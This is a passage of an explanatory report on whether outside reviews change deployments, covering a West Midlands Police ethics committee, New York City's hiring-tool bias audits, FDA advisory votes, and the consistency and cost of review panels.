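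### A police committee in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police, a large English force, has an ethics committee for its data analytics lab. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises the chief constable and the elected commissioner on whether each of the lab's projects should go ahead or change. The committee publishes minutes, so outsiders can follow some of its advice over time.

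Some of that advice had an effect. Minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2022) record that analysts studying knife crime had examined wider social and economic causes after the committee advised them to. In other cases the police resisted. One request was for outside lawyers to reassess the police legal service's guidance on a modern-slavery project. The reply was that there was no known precedent and that it wasn't clear what a second opinion would add (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). In the Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024), the chair asks whether a senior officer will attend future meetings, which suggests that the people who could act on the advice weren't always present.

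The committee's best-known refusal may not have changed what was deployed. In 2020, a national police analytics project led by the force disclosed that a coding error had made its model for predicting gun and knife violence far less accurate than it had claimed. The committee unanimously rejected the model, but the project's own data scientists had found the error and might have dropped the model anyway.

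*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is a preliminary study of the committee. It found that the committee had supported operational policing without impeding it and had led to more responsible use of AI, according to the University of Northampton. However, Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee, according to her article *Bridging the gap*. Her team worked in partnership with the force and the commissioner's office, Northumbria University reports. Insiders know which advice mattered, but they also have reasons to think well of their own committee. A log published by the force, comparing each recommendation with the system it eventually used, would be more convincing.

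### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 without violating it, though the result might cause legal problems under other laws.

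In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of these employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

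One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, to comply with the law. The law had changed what this company deployed, but a count of published audits would not distinguish it from a company unaware of the law.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because those results could help someone who sues them. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

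Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later analysed all 116 audits they could find from before early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Even the published audits often lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 200 applicants don't state their sex. If all 200 are women and only 40 advance, the true ratio is 0.73.

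The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely in response to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

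Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't know whether the law was reducing discrimination. A central register would help, provided employers that claimed an exemption also had to record the exemption there and give their reasons.

### The FDA's outside advisers

American drug regulation has a much longer record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds public advisory votes of outside experts and then announces its own decision. It checks the experts' financial interests before each meeting and discloses the waivers it grants to those with conflicts. Joseph Daval and colleagues at Harvard examined votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021, and found that the FDA granted approval after 97 per cent of favourable votes and withheld it after 67 per cent of unfavourable ones.

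The FDA therefore agreed with its advisers most of the time, but this doesn't show how much they influenced it, because both read the same evidence and would often have reached the same conclusion separately. The disagreements are more informative. In most of them, the FDA approved something its advisers had opposed, though in some of these cases the manufacturer may have come back with better evidence.

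The FDA's approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is harder to defend. In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 advisers whether the main favourable trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain, a basis for approval that the agency hadn't put to its advisory committee. Three members of the committee then resigned.

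The FDA's digital health committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, a subject very close to the invented interview assistant. Members considered hypothetical chatbots for treating depression and discussed the danger of missing suicidal thoughts, the need for clinical trials and monitoring after launch, and when a human clinician should step in. They didn't vote on a product, and the FDA had not authorised any generative-AI device for mental health at the time, so the meeting can't show whether the agency follows such advice.

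### Would another panel have agreed?

A review can change a project in ways that depend partly on who the reviewers happen to be. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26 per cent) in 2014 and 23 per cent of 882 papers in 2021. NeurIPS rejects most papers, so the committees could agree on many rejections, which kept these rates down. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

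Conferences choose papers for a limited number of places, which forces close decisions that a deployment review may not face. Research ethics boards are more like deployment reviewers, because they judge whether a project is acceptable. The physician Lee Green and colleagues had to submit the same observational study to boards at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

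Inconsistent reviewers can still be useful. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular fault in the interview assistant, independently of the others. A panel of four will catch it 68 per cent of the time. Two such panels will disagree about it 43 per cent of the time, but either is much better than no panel.

Inconsistent review does give a rejected developer a reason to try elsewhere. If one health service turns the assistant down because of that fault, the next one's panel has a 32 per cent chance of missing it. In most of the 25 histories that Nishi and colleagues read, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new panel could easily overlook it. The researchers want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. A health service could likewise require developers to disclose any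 objections that other customers' reviewers raised.

### Effects that leave no record

A review board's records can be a misleading measure of its influence. In 2013/14, a British research ethics committee covering the Black Country reviewed 42 projects and gave only three an unfavourable opinion, according to the Health Research Authority. The low number may mean that the committee was too lenient, or that researchers wrote better proposals because they knew the committee would read them.

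Review can affect many more projects than a panel's records show. Suppose a health service has plans for 50 AI tools when it announces a review panel. Project teams quietly drop five and fix faults in 15 more before they apply. The panel receives the remaining 45, asks for changes to six and rejects none, so its records show that it changed 13 per cent of the projects it received. Review affected 26 of the original 50, or 52 per cent, if the announcement prompted the teams' earlier decisions, but only six, or 12 per cent, if the teams would have dropped or fixed those 20 anyway.

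| What the record shows | Why review may have done more | Why it may have done less |
|---|---|---|
| The panel rejects almost nothing | Teams dropped their worst projects before applying | The panel approves whatever it sees |
| A team changes its design after a review | The team also designs its next project better | It had already planned the change |
| Reviewed organisations report fewer failures | They look harder, so they find failures that others miss | Careful organisations are more likely to ask for a review |

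The problem in the last row particularly affects voluntary schemes. Companies that invite evaluators may already be safer than those that refuse, so someone comparing the two could mistakenly attribute the difference to the evaluation. The Gujarat experiment avoided this by randomly assigning factories to the new system.

A regulator with more AI projects than reviewers could do the same by drawing lots for review places, then following every project, including those that teams abandoned. If 10 per cent of unreviewed deployments caused serious harm and review halved that, the regulator would need about 430 deployments in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing designs would take far fewer projects because design changes are more common than serious harm, but they don't always make a deployment safer.

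A single health service can't run such an experiment, but it could keep better records. Before announcing a review, it could store a dated copy of the plan for the interview assistant. After launch, someone outside the project could compare the plan with what patients got and ask the team which changes it would have made without the review. The answers would be imperfect but more informative than a count of approvals.

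### Time and money

Stanford's process is fairly light. The panel's exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks, and the statement was usually about a page long. No interviewee thought it should be shorter, but nearly all said they wouldn't have time to take part if the process became more burdensome. Stanford HAI warns that adding ethical questions to grant reviews takes extra time and expertise, and suggests that adding one or two people to an existing panel may be quicker than setting up a separate one.

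The work of getting approval multiplies when several bodies review the same project. Green and colleagues' staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months getting their study through the 43 boards, or roughly 109 hours per site. In Britain, the correspondence over approvals for one study of how health services share patients' data ran from February 2013 to February 2016, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The approvals may have delayed the study by less than three years, since some of the work could have gone on in the meantime. Britain has since introduced a new approval system. Mila Petrova, who led the research on those approvals, said that even people inside the system were struck by the figures, because the work is "largely invisible when done piecemeal".

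An AI developer that sells the same assistant to 43 hospitals could face the same duplication. The hospitals could share one technical review of the model and each check only what differs locally, such as which languages its patients speak and how many nurses work at night. This would save most of the time spent on review, but it would make every hospital depend on the same reviewers. If all the Veterans Affairs sites had relied on the one board that exempted the study, nobody would have reviewed it.
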